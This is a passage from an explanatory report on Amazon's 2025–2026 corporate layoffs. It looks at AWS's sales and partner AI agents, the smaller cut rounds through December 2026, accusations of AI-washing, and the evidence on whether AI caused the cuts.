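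The potential saving is larger. In an internal survey described in AWS's account of the 2024 version, field teams estimated that they spent about a third of their time preparing for customer conversations and at least another 20% on administration. Halving both would free about a quarter of their time. Before AWS launched an AI assistant in October 2024 to draft yearly customer plans, account managers needed up to 40 hours to write a plan for one customer, according to the company.

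These figures mostly cover preparation and record-keeping, and none of them measures how much specialist time an agent saves. They therefore cannot show how many cybersecurity or networking experts AWS could do without.

### Whether AWS wanted to replace the specialists

Former AWS employees told The Information that the automation seemed aimed at the work of the groups that had lost people. AWS spokespeople said the company wanted to relieve employees of repetitive tasks, not replace them. One spokesperson repeated Amazon's usual explanation about management layers and bureaucracy. The spokesperson also said, as the company had in October, that "AI was not the reason behind the vast majority of recent role reductions."

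Both sides could be describing the tool accurately. If, for example, 1,000 specialists spent 30% of their time on routine questions and an agent took over all of that work, AWS could keep all 1,000 and give them more time for difficult cases, or it could cover the remaining work with 700. The choice would depend on how much difficult work customers bring and how much AWS is willing to spend on it.

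The spokesperson's statement covers the layoffs as a whole, so it does not settle which choice AWS made. If AI was not the reason for 95% of January's 16,000 cuts, it could still have been the reason for the other 800. TradingPedia put the recent cuts in the groups that The Information described at hundreds of roles, which could fit within those 800. The published excerpts contain no statement from AWS that AI had nothing to do with the specialists' layoffs in particular.

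The former employees could see which groups had shrunk, but may not have known why managers chose those groups. AWS was building agents for many parts of its sales organization, and the layoffs affected many teams, so some of the new tools would probably have overlapped with jobs Amazon had cut even if the two were unrelated.

AWS also had older reasons to change its specialist teams. Gardizy, in *AWS Overhauls 60,000-Person Sales Team to Fix ‘Fiefdoms,’ Customer Complaints*, described a plan by Matt Garman, then head of sales, to merge teams with conflicting strategies and change how AWS assigned technical staff to customers, some of whom were dissatisfied. Campus Technology's *AWS Plans to Lay Off Hundreds of Tech, Sales, and Marketing Staff* (2024) says The Information reported the plan in December 2023 and mentions it as background to AWS's layoffs in April 2024.

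That June, Garman combined the specialist organization with the team that managed partners, according to a message to staff Amazon published. Merging teams can create duplicate jobs whether or not the company uses AI. The two agents The Information described in 2026 covered work from both teams.

Speed gave AWS a reason, separate from pay, to rely less on specialists for customer requests. McKinsey describes a financial institution that told AWS a smaller competitor had used AI to produce a business and technical solution in two hours. AWS had needed several hand-offs between experts to do something comparable.

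### What the timing shows

AWS was still building the agent in March, so The Information's story is not evidence that a finished tool had already replaced the specialists who lost their jobs in January.

Earlier tools could still have reduced the need for specialists. Field Advisor had been answering questions since April 2024, well before either round of layoffs, and thousands of employees had used the first version. If salespeople were taking fewer questions to specialists as a result, managers might have concluded that they needed fewer specialists. AWS has not published the figures needed to test this, such as the number of questions specialists received before and after the launch.

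AWS had also cut specialists in July 2025, at least eight months before The Information reported on the new agent. It laid off hundreds of people, including specialists who helped customers develop product ideas and sold them existing services, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Eliminates Hundreds of Cloud Computing Jobs*. RTTNews' *Amazon Cuts Jobs At AWS Amid Strategic Restructuring And Growth Slowdown* (2025) names the AWS Worldwide Specialist Organization among the groups affected. Amazon told PYMNTS that the cuts came from a review of areas it could streamline and were not related to AI.

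Managers may still have made the January cuts expecting agents to take over some of the work soon. The case for this is stronger with the partner agents than with the specialist agent. AWS released the partner agents less than seven weeks after announcing the layoffs, and partners had already tested them, so the managers responsible for partner sales very likely knew in January that these agents were coming. It is unclear when AWS began building the specialist agent.

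AWS may also have made the cuts for other reasons and then built the agent to help the remaining staff cope. EMARKETER saw the agents as an example of how companies may use automation to offset workforce reductions. The former employees' account fits this explanation as well as it fits a plan to replace people. AWS has not published the date it approved the project or its staffing plans for the specialist teams, which could help distinguish between the two explanations.

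### What became of the agents later in 2026

In May, the partner agents also began creating records of new deals from a short conversation or an uploaded document, according to AWS (2026). In June, they began guiding new partners through registration, tax forms and other steps, according to AWS (2026).

A bigger change in June was that the agents started assessing every deal that partners submitted. Thayer and Kandaswamy, in *Sell smarter with AWS*, explain that each deal receives a quality score, which helps determine who works on it:

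- **AWS field-engaged:** An AWS sales team works directly with the partner.
- **Agent-engaged:** The agent suggests how to strengthen the submission, which makes help from an AWS sales team more likely.
- **Partner-led:** The partner runs the deal with support from the agent.

AWS (2026) said the change "eliminates waiting for manual review." This is more direct evidence of automation than anything known about the specialist agent, because software took over a check that partners had previously waited for a person to do. The software also helped determine which partners received human attention. AWS did not say how many employees had reviewed deals or whether any of them lost their jobs.

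AWS does not appear to have announced the specialist agent as a finished product. McKinsey's account suggests it may have become part of something larger, because AWS was moving away from separate tools. Employees increasingly used agents through Quick, a desktop application that also gave them access to company information. One account manager had set up a morning briefing that drew on all their customers' earnings calls.

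More than 90% of the intended users adopted one tool for finding new customers, but its overall adoption seemed to stall below 50% after AWS offered it to people whose work it did not suit. Employees and managers were often unsure which agents to use, and setting them up took time. AWS still struggled to prove that the time saved improved business results. These admissions are more credible than the article's success stories because McKinsey works with AWS to sell consulting services and has an interest in presenting it favorably.

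If AWS still could not measure the agents' value well by the summer, managers who cut specialists in January because they were expecting the agents would have had little evidence of how many they could do without.

McKinsey's examples also show how an agent could reduce the need for technical staff without answering specialist questions. After a customer mentioned a new priority over dinner, an account manager used an agent that night to build a tailored demonstration and presented it at the customer's conference the next day. Building one would often have required an engineer's help. But AWS still employed solutions architects, and one told McKinsey that agents had removed the need for a 30-minute briefing on each customer, which left more time to build prototypes.

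McKinsey's figure of nearly 40,000 field staff is a third lower than the 60,000 people Gardizy reported in 2023, but the earlier number probably covers more types of job. The two figures therefore do not show how many sales jobs agents replaced.

In *Amazon is spending billions on deploying engineers into customers*, Hale (2026) reported in July that AWS's new team of AI engineers would work inside customers' businesses. AWS evidently still wanted people to do technical work for customers, but it did not say whether it would offer the new jobs to any of the specialists it had laid off.

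## Smaller rounds of cuts from February to December 2026

Amazon made at least six smaller rounds of layoffs after January 2026, starting with robotics in March and ending with retail and human resources in December. None is known to have affected more than about 1,000 people, and Amazon did not announce another companywide round in the ten months after January. The company said little about AI when it confirmed these cuts, but Jassy continued to say that AI would reduce the number of people many jobs require. The corporate workforce is probably smaller than it was when he made his forecast in June 2025, but Amazon has not published a figure that confirms this.

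### The later rounds

The table includes two filings in Washington State that collect small cuts from several teams.

| Date in 2026 | Part of Amazon | Jobs cut |
|---|---|---|
| March 3 | Robotics | At least 100 |
| May | Selling Partner Services | "A relatively small number" |
| May to early June | Various teams in Washington | 57 |
| July 22 | Artificial general intelligence | Not disclosed |
| Filing of August 31 | Corporate and warehouse jobs in Washington | 121 |
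| October 6–7 | Retail, including customer service and seller support | Fewer than 1,000 |
| October 28 | Devices and services | About 250 |
| December 1 | Retail, including books and Kindle, and human resources | Fewer than 1,000 |

The published figures add up to roughly 2,500 jobs at most, if the robotics figure was close to 100. That is 0.7% of Amazon's 350,000 corporate employees, and about a twelfth of the 30,000 jobs cut in the two large rounds. The true total could be higher, because two of the smaller rounds have no published figure. The figures for robotics, devices and December come from unnamed sources, not from Amazon. Some jobs may also be counted twice, since the 57 Washington cuts could include people from Selling Partner Services.

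None of these rounds took place in February. The 2,198 Washington layoffs that GeekWire's *Filing shows Amazon cut 57 tech jobs in Washington state* lists under February are from the January cuts.

### Robotics and seller services

The robotics division designs robots and other machines, mainly for Amazon's warehouses. Amazon laid off at least 100 of the division's office employees on March 3, according to two people cited in *Amazon cuts more jobs; this time in robotics unit* (Bensinger, 2026). Scott Dresser, the vice president in charge, called the cuts "difficult but necessary" in a memo quoted in TechRepublic's *Robots Rise, Humans Fall*. He also told staff that robotics remained a critical investment.

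Amazon may have cut some of these jobs because in January it had stopped developing Blue Jay, a robot with several arms that could pick up multiple items at once. The company had shown the robot at an event three months earlier. Amazon did not say whether the people it laid off had worked on Blue Jay.

In May, Amazon cut jobs in Selling Partner Services, which helps independent merchants set up accounts, arrange logistics and manage their business on its marketplace. A spokesperson said the company had eliminated the jobs after "a recent review," according to Outlook Business' *Amazon cuts more jobs after 30000 layoffs*.

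### The Washington filings of the summer

The 57 employees in the first Washington filing included 16 software engineers, along with product managers, marketing staff and some directors and senior managers. Nine of the 57 worked remotely. Amazon had notified the employees throughout May and in early June, and their jobs were due to end in August.

Amazon spokesperson Brad Glasser told GeekWire that "a few businesses" had each made small changes, most of which affected fewer than five employees. If so, one or two businesses must have accounted for most of the 57.

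Amazon had to file because the layoffs together passed the state's threshold of 50 within 30 days. If the same businesses had spread the layoffs over a longer period, Amazon might not have had to disclose them. So it could have made other small cuts in 2026, in Washington or elsewhere, that never became public.

The second filing, at the end of August, covered 121 jobs, both warehouse and corporate. The largest group was 49 people in one Bellevue building (Schlosser, 2026, *Amazon lays off 121 workers across corporate and fulfillment jobs in Washington*). They ranged from entry-level software engineers and applied scientists to senior software managers and a vice president of legal. Some may have worked on AI models, but this can't be confirmed from their titles.

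### The artificial general intelligence unit

On July 22, Amazon confirmed that it was cutting jobs in its artificial general intelligence (AGI) organization, which builds its large AI models, but would not say how many. AGI usually means a still theoretical AI that could learn and apply knowledge as broadly as a person can.

Amazon told Millward (2026), in a statement reported in *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report*, that building large models remained one of its most important projects. It said it was "sharpening our focus on the initiatives that matter most for customers" and would continue to invest in some areas. David Luan, who had led the AGI Lab and its research on agents, had left in the preceding months.

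The employees cut in this round worked on AI, and Amazon attributed their layoffs to a change in priorities, not to the automation that Jassy had predicted would reduce jobs. Eight days later, Jassy told investors that AWS could succeed without a leading model of its own, which suggests that Amazon saw some room to spend less on model development. He had advised employees to embrace AI, but expertise in it did not keep these people in their jobs.

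Amazon offered US employees in the unit much the same terms as in January, including 90 days of pay and benefits.

### Retail and devices in October

The next round came during Prime Big Deal Days, Amazon's two-day October sale. *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026) reported that the cuts affected customer service, selling partner support and retail engineering, among other teams. *Amazon to cut nearly 1,000 white-collar jobs across stores division* (Sinkewicz, 2026) put the total at fewer than 1,000, including employees in the United States, India and the United Kingdom.

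By the end of the month, a Reuters story published by Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cuts more jobs, in devices unit, after flurry of product rollouts* (2026), described the round as about 1,000 jobs, a figure that had earlier been the upper limit. Bishop's "hundreds" is the safer description.

That Reuters story was mainly about the cuts of October 28, when Amazon laid off up to 250 people in devices and services, most of them in software development. The company notified them by text message and email early that morning. Cherie Robinson, a human resources vice president, attributed the decision to "a thorough review of our structure." A spokesperson said the cuts would help the unit "operate more efficiently and better align with our product roadmap."

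The layoffs followed several weeks of product launches, including new Kindles and tablets. Launching a product can reduce the need for developers, at least until work on the next one begins, so the launches may explain the layoffs without any role for AI coding tools. But Amazon did not say which products the employees had worked on, and a unit could also become more efficient by using more AI.

### The 95 Washington jobs disclosed in November

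On November 3, Washington published a notice covering about 95 Amazon jobs. According to Bishop (2026), in *Filing*, a company spokesperson confirmed that these jobs were part of the retail layoffs already reported in October. Adding them to October's total would count them twice.

The affected employees work in Seattle, Bellevue, Redmond, Sumner and Pasco, or remotely. Their departure dates run from December 7, 2026, to January 25, 2027, according to KIRO 7's *Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees* (2026).

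These dates do not quite match an October announcement. Amazon's notice said that employees had received at least 90 days' warning, and 90 days before December 7 is September 8, a month before the retail cuts became public. Amazon may have told some retail employees early and the larger group in October.

### Books, Kindle and human resources in December

On December 1, Amazon laid off employees in its Stores business and in human resources. The affected teams included books, Kindle and Amazon Business, which sells to companies and other organizations. The cuts came on the second day of re:Invent, the annual AWS conference in Las Vegas.

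*Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (EconoTimes, 2026) cites a Reuters source who said fewer than 1,000 people were affected and a GeekWire report of a few hundred. The lower estimate is probably closer, because *Amazon retail division sees job cuts, again* (James, 2026) gives a figure of about 300.

Glasser said Amazon had adjusted some teams because the new structure would "better enable us to deliver on our priorities." The Kindle cuts, like the device cuts in October, followed a launch. Amazon had released a redesigned, more expensive Kindle with an aluminum body that year, according to InfoQuest's *Amazon เดินหน้าปลดพนักงานออฟฟิศในหลายแผนก สวนทางงานใหญ่ AWS สุดอลังการ* (2026).

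### What Amazon said about AI

Amazon's quoted explanations for these rounds were brief and similar. The company said in March and May that it had reviewed its teams, in July that it had changed its focus, in October that it had aligned staffing with products, and in December that it had adjusted its structure. Only the July explanation mentioned AI, in reference to the models Amazon was building. None mentioned management layers or bureaucracy, the reasons Amazon had given for the two large rounds.

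These explanations are too general to test. Almost any layoff follows some review, and a company could adjust its structure because of AI, a failed product or a smaller budget. AI may therefore still have been a factor, even though Amazon did not mention it.

Amazon's December denial is poorly documented. *Amazon Layoffs Hit Hundreds as Company Says AI Isn't to Blame* (Grace L., 2026) reported that Amazon insisted AI had nothing to do with the cuts, but quoted no one saying so. EconoTimes wrote only that Amazon had not said AI directly caused them, which is a weaker claim. Grace L. also reported that Amazon had described the December layoffs as part of cuts it had already announced. According to KIRO 7, that remark was about the 95 jobs disclosed in November.

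A denial would have been consistent with AWS's statement in March that AI was not the reason for the vast majority of recent cuts. But that statement came before most of the smaller rounds, and it allowed for exceptions.

Some reporters continued to write that Amazon had linked the cuts to AI. In March, Bensinger wrote that the company had tied its 30,000 job cuts to efficiency gains from AI as well as to culture. But Jassy had said in October 2025 that the first 14,000 were not really AI-driven, at least not at that time, and Galetti's announcement of the other 16,000 did not mention AI.

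### Whether Amazon kept to its plan

In January, Galetti had told employees that Amazon did not plan to "announce broad reductions every few months." She did not define "broad," but the two rounds she was discussing suggest a reasonable standard. Each affected many divisions, eliminated at least 4% of corporate jobs and came with a memo to the whole company.

None of the later rounds was close in size to January's 16,000 job cuts. Even 1,000 jobs is less than 0.3% of Amazon's corporate workforce, and each round was concentrated in one or two divisions. Judged by the size and concentration of these cuts, Amazon had kept to its stated plan as of early December. It confirmed several of the rounds only after reporters asked.

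Bensinger noted that Amazon had also made small cuts in the year before January, in units including devices, books, podcasts and public relations. Galetti anticipated more in her memo, saying that teams would continue to evaluate themselves "just as we always have," as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees to prioritize growth areas* (2026). The smaller rounds were therefore consistent with how Amazon normally operated.

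But the employees presumably wanted to know whether they could stop worrying about layoffs, and some of them could not. Excluding the two Washington filings, Amazon made six known rounds of cuts between March 3 and December 1, or about one every eight weeks. That is more often than "every few months," though each round was much smaller.

The risk was also uneven. The average corporate employee had around a 1% chance of losing their job in one of these rounds, compared with almost 9% in the two large ones. Employees in some groups had more reason to worry, because Amazon cut jobs there more than once. It cut retail jobs in both October and December, and jobs supporting independent sellers in both May and October. Human resources lost staff in December after losing them in both large rounds.

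Galetti's statement was therefore accurate for the company as a whole, but employees on any particular team could take little reassurance from it. Several small rounds could add up to a broad reduction without Amazon announcing one, though they had not done so by December. At the 2026 pace, small rounds would take roughly a decade to eliminate 30,000 jobs.

### What Jassy said about AI and jobs in 2026

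In Davos in January 2026, Jassy said Amazon was not using AI to replace the employees it laid off. Later that year, he told CNBC that many jobs would need fewer people, although AI would also create new ones. The statements are compatible because the first was about layoffs Amazon had already decided on and the second was about the future.

Jassy's annual letter to shareholders gave a more specific example of what AI could do. According to AllMind AI's *What Andy Jassy's shareholder letter tells us about his vision*, six engineers built Mantle, a new system for running AI models on Amazon's Bedrock service, in 76 days. A project like that would typically have taken 40 people a year. Six people working for 76 calendar days is about 1.25 person-years, so the team used about one thirty-second of the usual labor.

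This project supports Jassy's forecast better than anything in his June 2025 memo, which had no example of an office team doing the same work with fewer people. But it is only one project, and he presumably chose it because it went well. The 40-person figure is an estimate, since nobody built the same system the old way for comparison. Building a new system can also be faster than changing an old one, particularly with a team of unusually good engineers.

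Even if such gains became common, Amazon could assign the other 34 engineers to new projects instead of employing fewer. Employees' messages in January indicated layoffs in Bedrock, but no evidence connects them to Mantle.

In July, Jassy defended Amazon's AI spending to investors with arguments about customer demand and the return on servers. These arguments did not depend on Amazon employing fewer people.

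### Whether the corporate workforce has shrunk

Jassy predicted that Amazon's total corporate workforce would shrink, but its size depends on hiring and resignations as well as layoffs. Amazon has not published a new count. After both large rounds, AllMind AI still gave about 350,000 corporate employees, the same number reporters had used before the cuts. That number dates from early 2023, so its continued use is not evidence that Amazon had replaced everyone it laid off.

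The company's total employee count is not much help in measuring office layoffs either, because warehouse hiring can hide them. In the third quarter of 2025, the total rose by 32,000, to 1.578 million, according to EcommerceBytes. It was slightly lower at the end of the year, but the employees laid off in October were still on the payroll then. The count also excludes contractors and temporary staff, so it would not show whether Amazon had moved some of the work to them.

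A simple calculation shows how much hiring it would take to cancel out the layoffs. Suppose Amazon started with 350,000 corporate employees, cut 30,000 jobs and lost another 5% of the original workforce, or 17,500 people, to resignations and retirements over a year:

| Corporate hires in the year | Workforce at the end | Net change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 302,500 | −47,500 |
| 11,000 | 313,500 | −36,500 |
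| 30,000 | 332,500 | −17,500 |
| 47,500 | 350,000 | 0 |
| 60,000 | 362,500 | +12,500 |

If 5% of its employees left on their own, Amazon would need 47,500 hires to stay the same size, and more if a larger share left. That is close to the 55,000 corporate and technical jobs it wanted to fill in September 2021, at the height of its expansion. The largest hiring plan it has disclosed for 2026 is for 11,000 interns and new graduates, and the interns are temporary. Amazon was also hiring AI engineers to work with AWS customers, but it has not published its total corporate hiring for the year.

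Amazon therefore probably had fewer corporate employees in December 2026 than when Jassy made his forecast 18 months earlier. If so, the number fell as he predicted, and sooner than "the next few years" required. But he had attributed the decline to efficiency gains from AI, and he later said that the October 2025 round of cuts, which was the first and the second-largest, had a different cause. By his account, most of the 14,000 jobs cut in that round are not evidence that his prediction about AI came true.

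## Whether AI caused the cuts, and the charge of AI-washing

Critics have accused Amazon both of using AI as an excuse for ordinary job cuts and of hiding AI's part in them. The public evidence fits overhiring better than it fits either accusation, although some managers may have cut jobs because they expected AI to save work later. National studies find clearer signs that AI has affected the hiring of young workers than that it has caused layoffs, but they can't show why a particular company let people go.

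### Two opposite accusations

AI-washing means blaming AI for job cuts made for other reasons. *If AI is roiling the job market, the data isn't showing it* (Rogelberg, 2026) quotes the consulting firm Oxford Economics, which suspected some companies of trying to "dress up layoffs as a good news story" when the real cause was something like past overhiring. Martha Gimbel, executive director of the Yale Budget Lab, told Rogelberg that blaming AI lets chief executives avoid admitting to investors that they have handled tariffs or other economic problems badly.

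Neither accused Amazon by name. Rogelberg connected the charge to Amazon by discussing AI-washing in an article about the previous week's 16,000 job cuts, but also thought the lab's research gave some support to Amazon's denials. Gimbel imagined an executive telling investors that "the world is changing quickly." Galetti had written the same words in her October memo, but the phrase is too common to show that Gimbel was alluding to Amazon.

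The charge of AI-washing doesn't fit the January announcement well, because Galetti's memo did not mention AI. It fits the October 2025 announcement better, because Galetti then gave AI as a reason for Amazon to be leaner. But two days later Jassy attributed those cuts to culture when speaking to investors, the audience that AI-washing is meant to impress.

*‘AI-washing’ and ‘forever layoffs’* (Zillman, 2026) reports that the research firm Forrester uses the term more broadly, to include layoffs that companies make too early because they expect savings from AI. That is a different fault, because an executive who cuts jobs too early may sincerely believe the savings are coming. Zillman thought Amazon's cuts looked more like "trimming corporate bloat" than automation.

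The opposite accusation is that Amazon hid AI's part behind talk of culture. Gizmodo's *Amazon CEO Now Says AI Is Not Responsible for Recent Layoffs* came close to making it by contrasting Jassy's denial with the memo in which Galetti had named AI. The former AWS employees who thought new agents were aimed at the work done by teams that were shrinking implied something similar.

Amazon had a motive to play down AI because Jassy's June 2025 forecast had angered employees, but Gizmodo gave no example of AI doing the work of a laid-off Amazon employee. It cited a New York Times report that Amazon's automation team expected the company to avoid hiring more than 160,000 US workers by 2027. That estimate is about hiring rather than layoffs, and Gizmodo raised it as a risk to workers outside the corporate offices.

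Amazon has generally emphasized AI more when discussing its future workforce than when explaining layoffs. It might do this to protect its reputation, or because it honestly expects AI to matter later.

### Four explanations and what each predicts

There are four main explanations for the cuts, and they lead to different expectations about which jobs would go, when, and what would happen next.

| Explanation | Jobs most affected | Timing | Afterward |
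|---|---|---|---|
| AI had already taken over the work | Those where employees used AI tools successfully | After the tools worked | Remaining staff keep up without longer hours |
| Managers expected AI to take over the work | Those AI seemed likely to do soon | Before the tools were ready | Heavier workloads, and rehiring if the tools disappoint |
| AI spending squeezed the payroll | Expensive jobs of any kind | When spending plans rose | More cuts as spending grows |
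| Amazon had too many people and managers | Managers, recruiters and teams that had grown fastest | Any time after the hiring boom | Smaller cuts once the surplus is gone |

### Whether AI had already taken over the work

This explanation could be true even if AI did no one's whole job. If 320,000 corporate employees took over all the work of 350,000, each would have to do in 40 hours what used to take 43 hours and 45 minutes, an average saving of less than four hours a week. AWS reported that one feature of its sales assistant saved some representatives up to two hours a week, so several tools together could conceivably save four.

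But no public evidence shows savings of that size across Amazon's offices by October 2025, when the company had apparently decided roughly how large both rounds would be. Some engineers interviewed in 2026 said the tools often created extra work. The AWS security engineer described going from 40 hours a week to 80 after the first round, which is the opposite of what this explanation predicts, though that is only one account.

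The job titles don't show whether AI caused the cuts. Software engineers were the largest group in both Washington notices, and coding is among the tasks AI does best. But Amazon also cut lawyers, tax staff, recruiters and game developers, and it has not said that AI was doing their work.

Employers who cite AI for job cuts should be able to name the work it changes, according to the labor-data firm Lightcast and Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that counts announced job cuts (Human Resources Director, *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts*, 2026). Amazon's best example is the AWS agents that help partner firms register deals, but AWS launched them almost seven weeks after the January announcement. Amazon has never publicly linked any job it cut to a task that AI took over.

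### Whether managers cut jobs before the savings arrived

Many executives say they have cut jobs in anticipation of AI. Davenport and Srinivasan surveyed 1,006 senior executives in 11 countries and 32 industries, according to HRTech Cube's *Study*, and published their findings in *Companies Are Laying Off Workers Because of AI’s Potential—Not Its Performance* (2026) the day after Amazon announced the 16,000 cuts. According to The Work Forward's *The Self-Fulfilling AI Layoff Prophecy*, 39% had made low to moderate reductions in anticipation of AI, 21% had made large ones, and another 29% were hiring fewer people.

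These are percentages of executives, so they do not show how many people were affected. But they make it plausible that some Amazon managers did the same, especially after Jassy told the whole company to expect a smaller workforce. The managers in charge of partner sales very likely knew in January that new agents were coming.

Jassy's denial in October does not rule out this explanation, because he could not have known how every manager chose which jobs to cut. A manager deciding how many engineers a team would need in 2027 could have expected AI tools to improve and planned for fewer engineers without telling anyone.

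Cutting jobs early is risky if the savings do not arrive. Graham, a researcher on a survey of chief financial officers, told Fortune (2026) that the productivity gains executives saw were more a wish than an established fact. In a survey of 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue, the research firm Gartner found that 80% of the companies had reduced their workforces, but the reductions did not correlate with higher returns (Angelo, 2026).

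If Amazon cut too early, it would eventually have to rehire for similar jobs or accept less output. Amazon does not publish hiring by type of job, so outsiders cannot check whether it is rehiring. Remaining employees have reported heavier workloads, but that can happen after any layoff.

### Whether AI spending squeezed the payroll

AI can lead to layoffs without doing any of the workers' tasks, if a company cuts payroll to pay for data centers. Andy Challenger, an executive at an outplacement firm, said in April that even where AI was not replacing individual jobs, it was replacing "the money for those roles" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Forrester analyst J. P. Gownder made a similar argument about Amazon, telling HR Dive's sister publication that the company was betting it needed to invest more to compete with Microsoft, Google and other rivals.

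The mix of jobs cut fits this explanation well, because cutting engineers, lawyers and recruiters saves money whether or not AI can do their work. Galetti's October remark about shifting resources to the "biggest bets" also fits.

The amounts give less support to the idea that Amazon cut jobs to help fund its capital spending, because the estimated savings equal only about 3% to 4% of planned capital expenditure for 2026. Later events support it least, since Amazon raised its spending plans again in July but the later rounds of layoffs were small.

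Spending could still have influenced the size of the cuts. A finance department facing much higher depreciation costs may ask every division for savings, even if they cover only a small part of those costs.

### Whether Amazon had hired too many people

This explanation has the most evidence. Amazon's corporate headcount had tripled between 2017 and 2022, and Jassy was already blaming rapid hiring before AI tools were widely used at work. Managers made up about 22% of the October cuts in Washington, probably more than their share of the workforce, and recruiters lost jobs too. Scott Bickley of Info-Tech told HR Dive's sister publication that people did not appreciate "how big and bloated" Amazon had become after the pandemic. Chris Martin of the job-review site Glassdoor told Zillman that layoffs at healthy companies might be a "hangover effect" from the earlier competition for talent.

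Amazon's explanation is also unflattering. Oxford Economics called past overhiring the kind of bad news that companies try to disguise, and Jassy was chief executive for part of the hiring boom. His admission of overhiring makes the explanation somewhat more credible.

The main problem with attributing the cuts to pandemic overhiring is their timing. Amazon had already cut 27,000 jobs in 2022 and 2023, and it met its target for fewer managers per employee by March 2025, so it is unclear why a surplus from the pandemic would require 30,000 more cuts three years later. Axios found that technology companies were still correcting their pandemic hiring in 2025, so Amazon may have left some of the surplus in place the first time. Amazon may also have kept adding staff after 2023, but it has not published the figures.

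The rounds of cuts after January were small, as one would expect if the surplus was mostly gone. But Galetti had also told employees that Amazon did not plan broad cuts every few months, so the company had another reason to keep the later rounds small.

### How the explanations overlap

If coding tools make engineers faster and the amount of work stays the same, a team that was the right size in 2022 can become too large without hiring anyone. Jassy could then truthfully say that Amazon had too many people, even though AI had added to the surplus.

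Tighter budgets and expected savings from AI can also contribute to the same cuts. Suppose a director with 100 employees would have cut eight because of overhiring alone. The director also has less money for salaries and expects AI to save some work, so they cut 12 instead. Those two reasons explain the extra four cuts, but nobody could say which four of the 12 people lost their jobs because of them.

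AWS said that AI was not the reason for "the vast majority" of the cuts, but this leaves the problem unresolved because it allows only one reason per job. If the director gave overhiring as the main reason for all 12, the record would not mention AI.

One cause can also lead to another. If Amazon hired fewer junior engineers because it expected AI to do more of the coding, it would need fewer recruiters, and AI would have contributed to the recruiters' layoffs even though it did none of their work.

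### How many layoffs employers attribute to AI

Companies blamed AI for 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026, according to a count by Goldman Sachs economists Sarah Dong and Joseph Briggs. The count includes only layoffs that companies announced and attributed to AI, Lichtenberg reported. By that rule, it should exclude Amazon's January cuts. Whether it should include the October cuts depends on whether Goldman relied on Galetti's memo or Jassy's denial. Faisal (2026) noted in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* that the bank had not shown how it counts.

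Challenger, Gray & Christmas publishes a separate monthly count:

| Period | Announced cuts attributed to AI |
|---|---|
| January to November 2025 | 54,694 |
| January to November 2026 | 142,393 |
| May 2026 | 38,579 |
| October 2026 | 1,265 |

Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reported that the 2026 total of cuts attributed to AI was 21% of all announced cuts. The monthly figures vary widely. In November, employers announced 75,321 cuts for all reasons, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, and probably attributed roughly 28,000 of them to AI. The variation between May and November more likely depends on which large companies announced layoffs each month and how they chose to explain them than on changes in how useful AI was.

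The classification of one company's cuts can substantially change Challenger's count of AI-related layoffs. If Challenger counted all 14,000 of Amazon's October 2025 cuts as AI-related, they would make up about a quarter of its AI-related total for the first 11 months of that year. If it followed Jassy's explanation instead, it would count none of them.

These counts can overstate AI's part in job cuts. A company may name AI to impress investors, or because it expects savings that never come. If it names AI as one of several reasons for a large layoff, a count based on the announcement could attribute every job cut to AI.

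The counts can also understate AI's effect. A company that fears a backlash may leave AI out of its announcement, and one that stops replacing people who resign has no layoff to announce. The 208,000 layoffs Goldman counted average about 5,000 a month, but in June the bank used a model to estimate that AI was reducing employment in affected industries by about 11,000 jobs a month. The gap suggests that announced layoffs are only part of the effect, but it does not measure how much the count misses, because the figures cover different periods and the model's estimate is a net one.

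Goldman also asked its bankers about their clients in the fall of 2025. The bankers reported that 11% of companies were cutting jobs because of AI, as were 31% of those in technology, media and communications, according to Fortune (2025). The survey doesn't rely on press releases, but bankers may know little about why a client cut particular jobs. Fortune presented Amazon's 14,000 cuts as an example of the trend on the same day that Jassy said AI was not the reason for them.

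### Amazon's answer on New York's layoff form

New York was the first US state to ask employers directly whether automation contributed to a layoff. Governor Kathy Hochul announced the plan in January 2025, and the state's labor department added the question to its layoff notice form that March. Employers must say whether "technological innovation or automation" was a factor, according to the National Law Review. Those that answer yes must name the technology.

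HR Grapevine's *WARN filings* (2026) reported in February that Amazon, Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had all filed notices without selecting that reason. The article almost certainly covers Amazon's October layoffs of 660 people in Manhattan. It may also cover the 135 or so layoffs in January, though it appeared only two weeks after them.

By early 2026, the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, affecting nearly 28,300 people, and no employer had checked the AI box, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?*. Because every employer gave the same answer, the notices cannot be used to tell which of them replaced people with AI.

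Employers reported no AI-related layoffs in their New York notices, but nationally they attributed about 4.5% of the job cuts they announced in 2025 to AI. At that rate, the New York notices would have included about 1,270 AI-related layoffs. The real number may have been lower, because the cuts attributed to AI could have been in other states, but a total of zero suggests that some employers interpreted the question narrowly or preferred not to say.

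Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) warned of this reluctance before the question took effect. The question's wording adds to the problem. Gutstein and Uddin (2025), writing for a law firm, called the checkbox mandatory, but employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella in December 2026 that employers still needed clear guidance on "what counts and whether it's mandatory."

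Amazon's case shows why a definition matters. Galetti's October argument about AI and speed could have been enough to check the box if "contributed" is read broadly. Amazon evidently read the question more narrowly, perhaps as being about whether software had replaced the people it was laying off. Its answer is a formal statement to a state agency, which makes it slightly better evidence than a press comment, but it covers fewer than 3% of the 30,000 jobs and does not rule out cuts made to pay for AI or in anticipation of it.

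Other states have since passed their own rules. Giella reported that Connecticut's disclosure law took effect in October 2026, and that from July 2027 California will require employers to give notice when AI is responsible for a mass layoff. New York legislators have passed a broader bill that would require private employers to report how AI is affecting their workforce, and in August supporters urged Hochul to sign it (New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026)). None of these measures applied to Amazon's two large rounds of layoffs.

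### What labor-market studies have found

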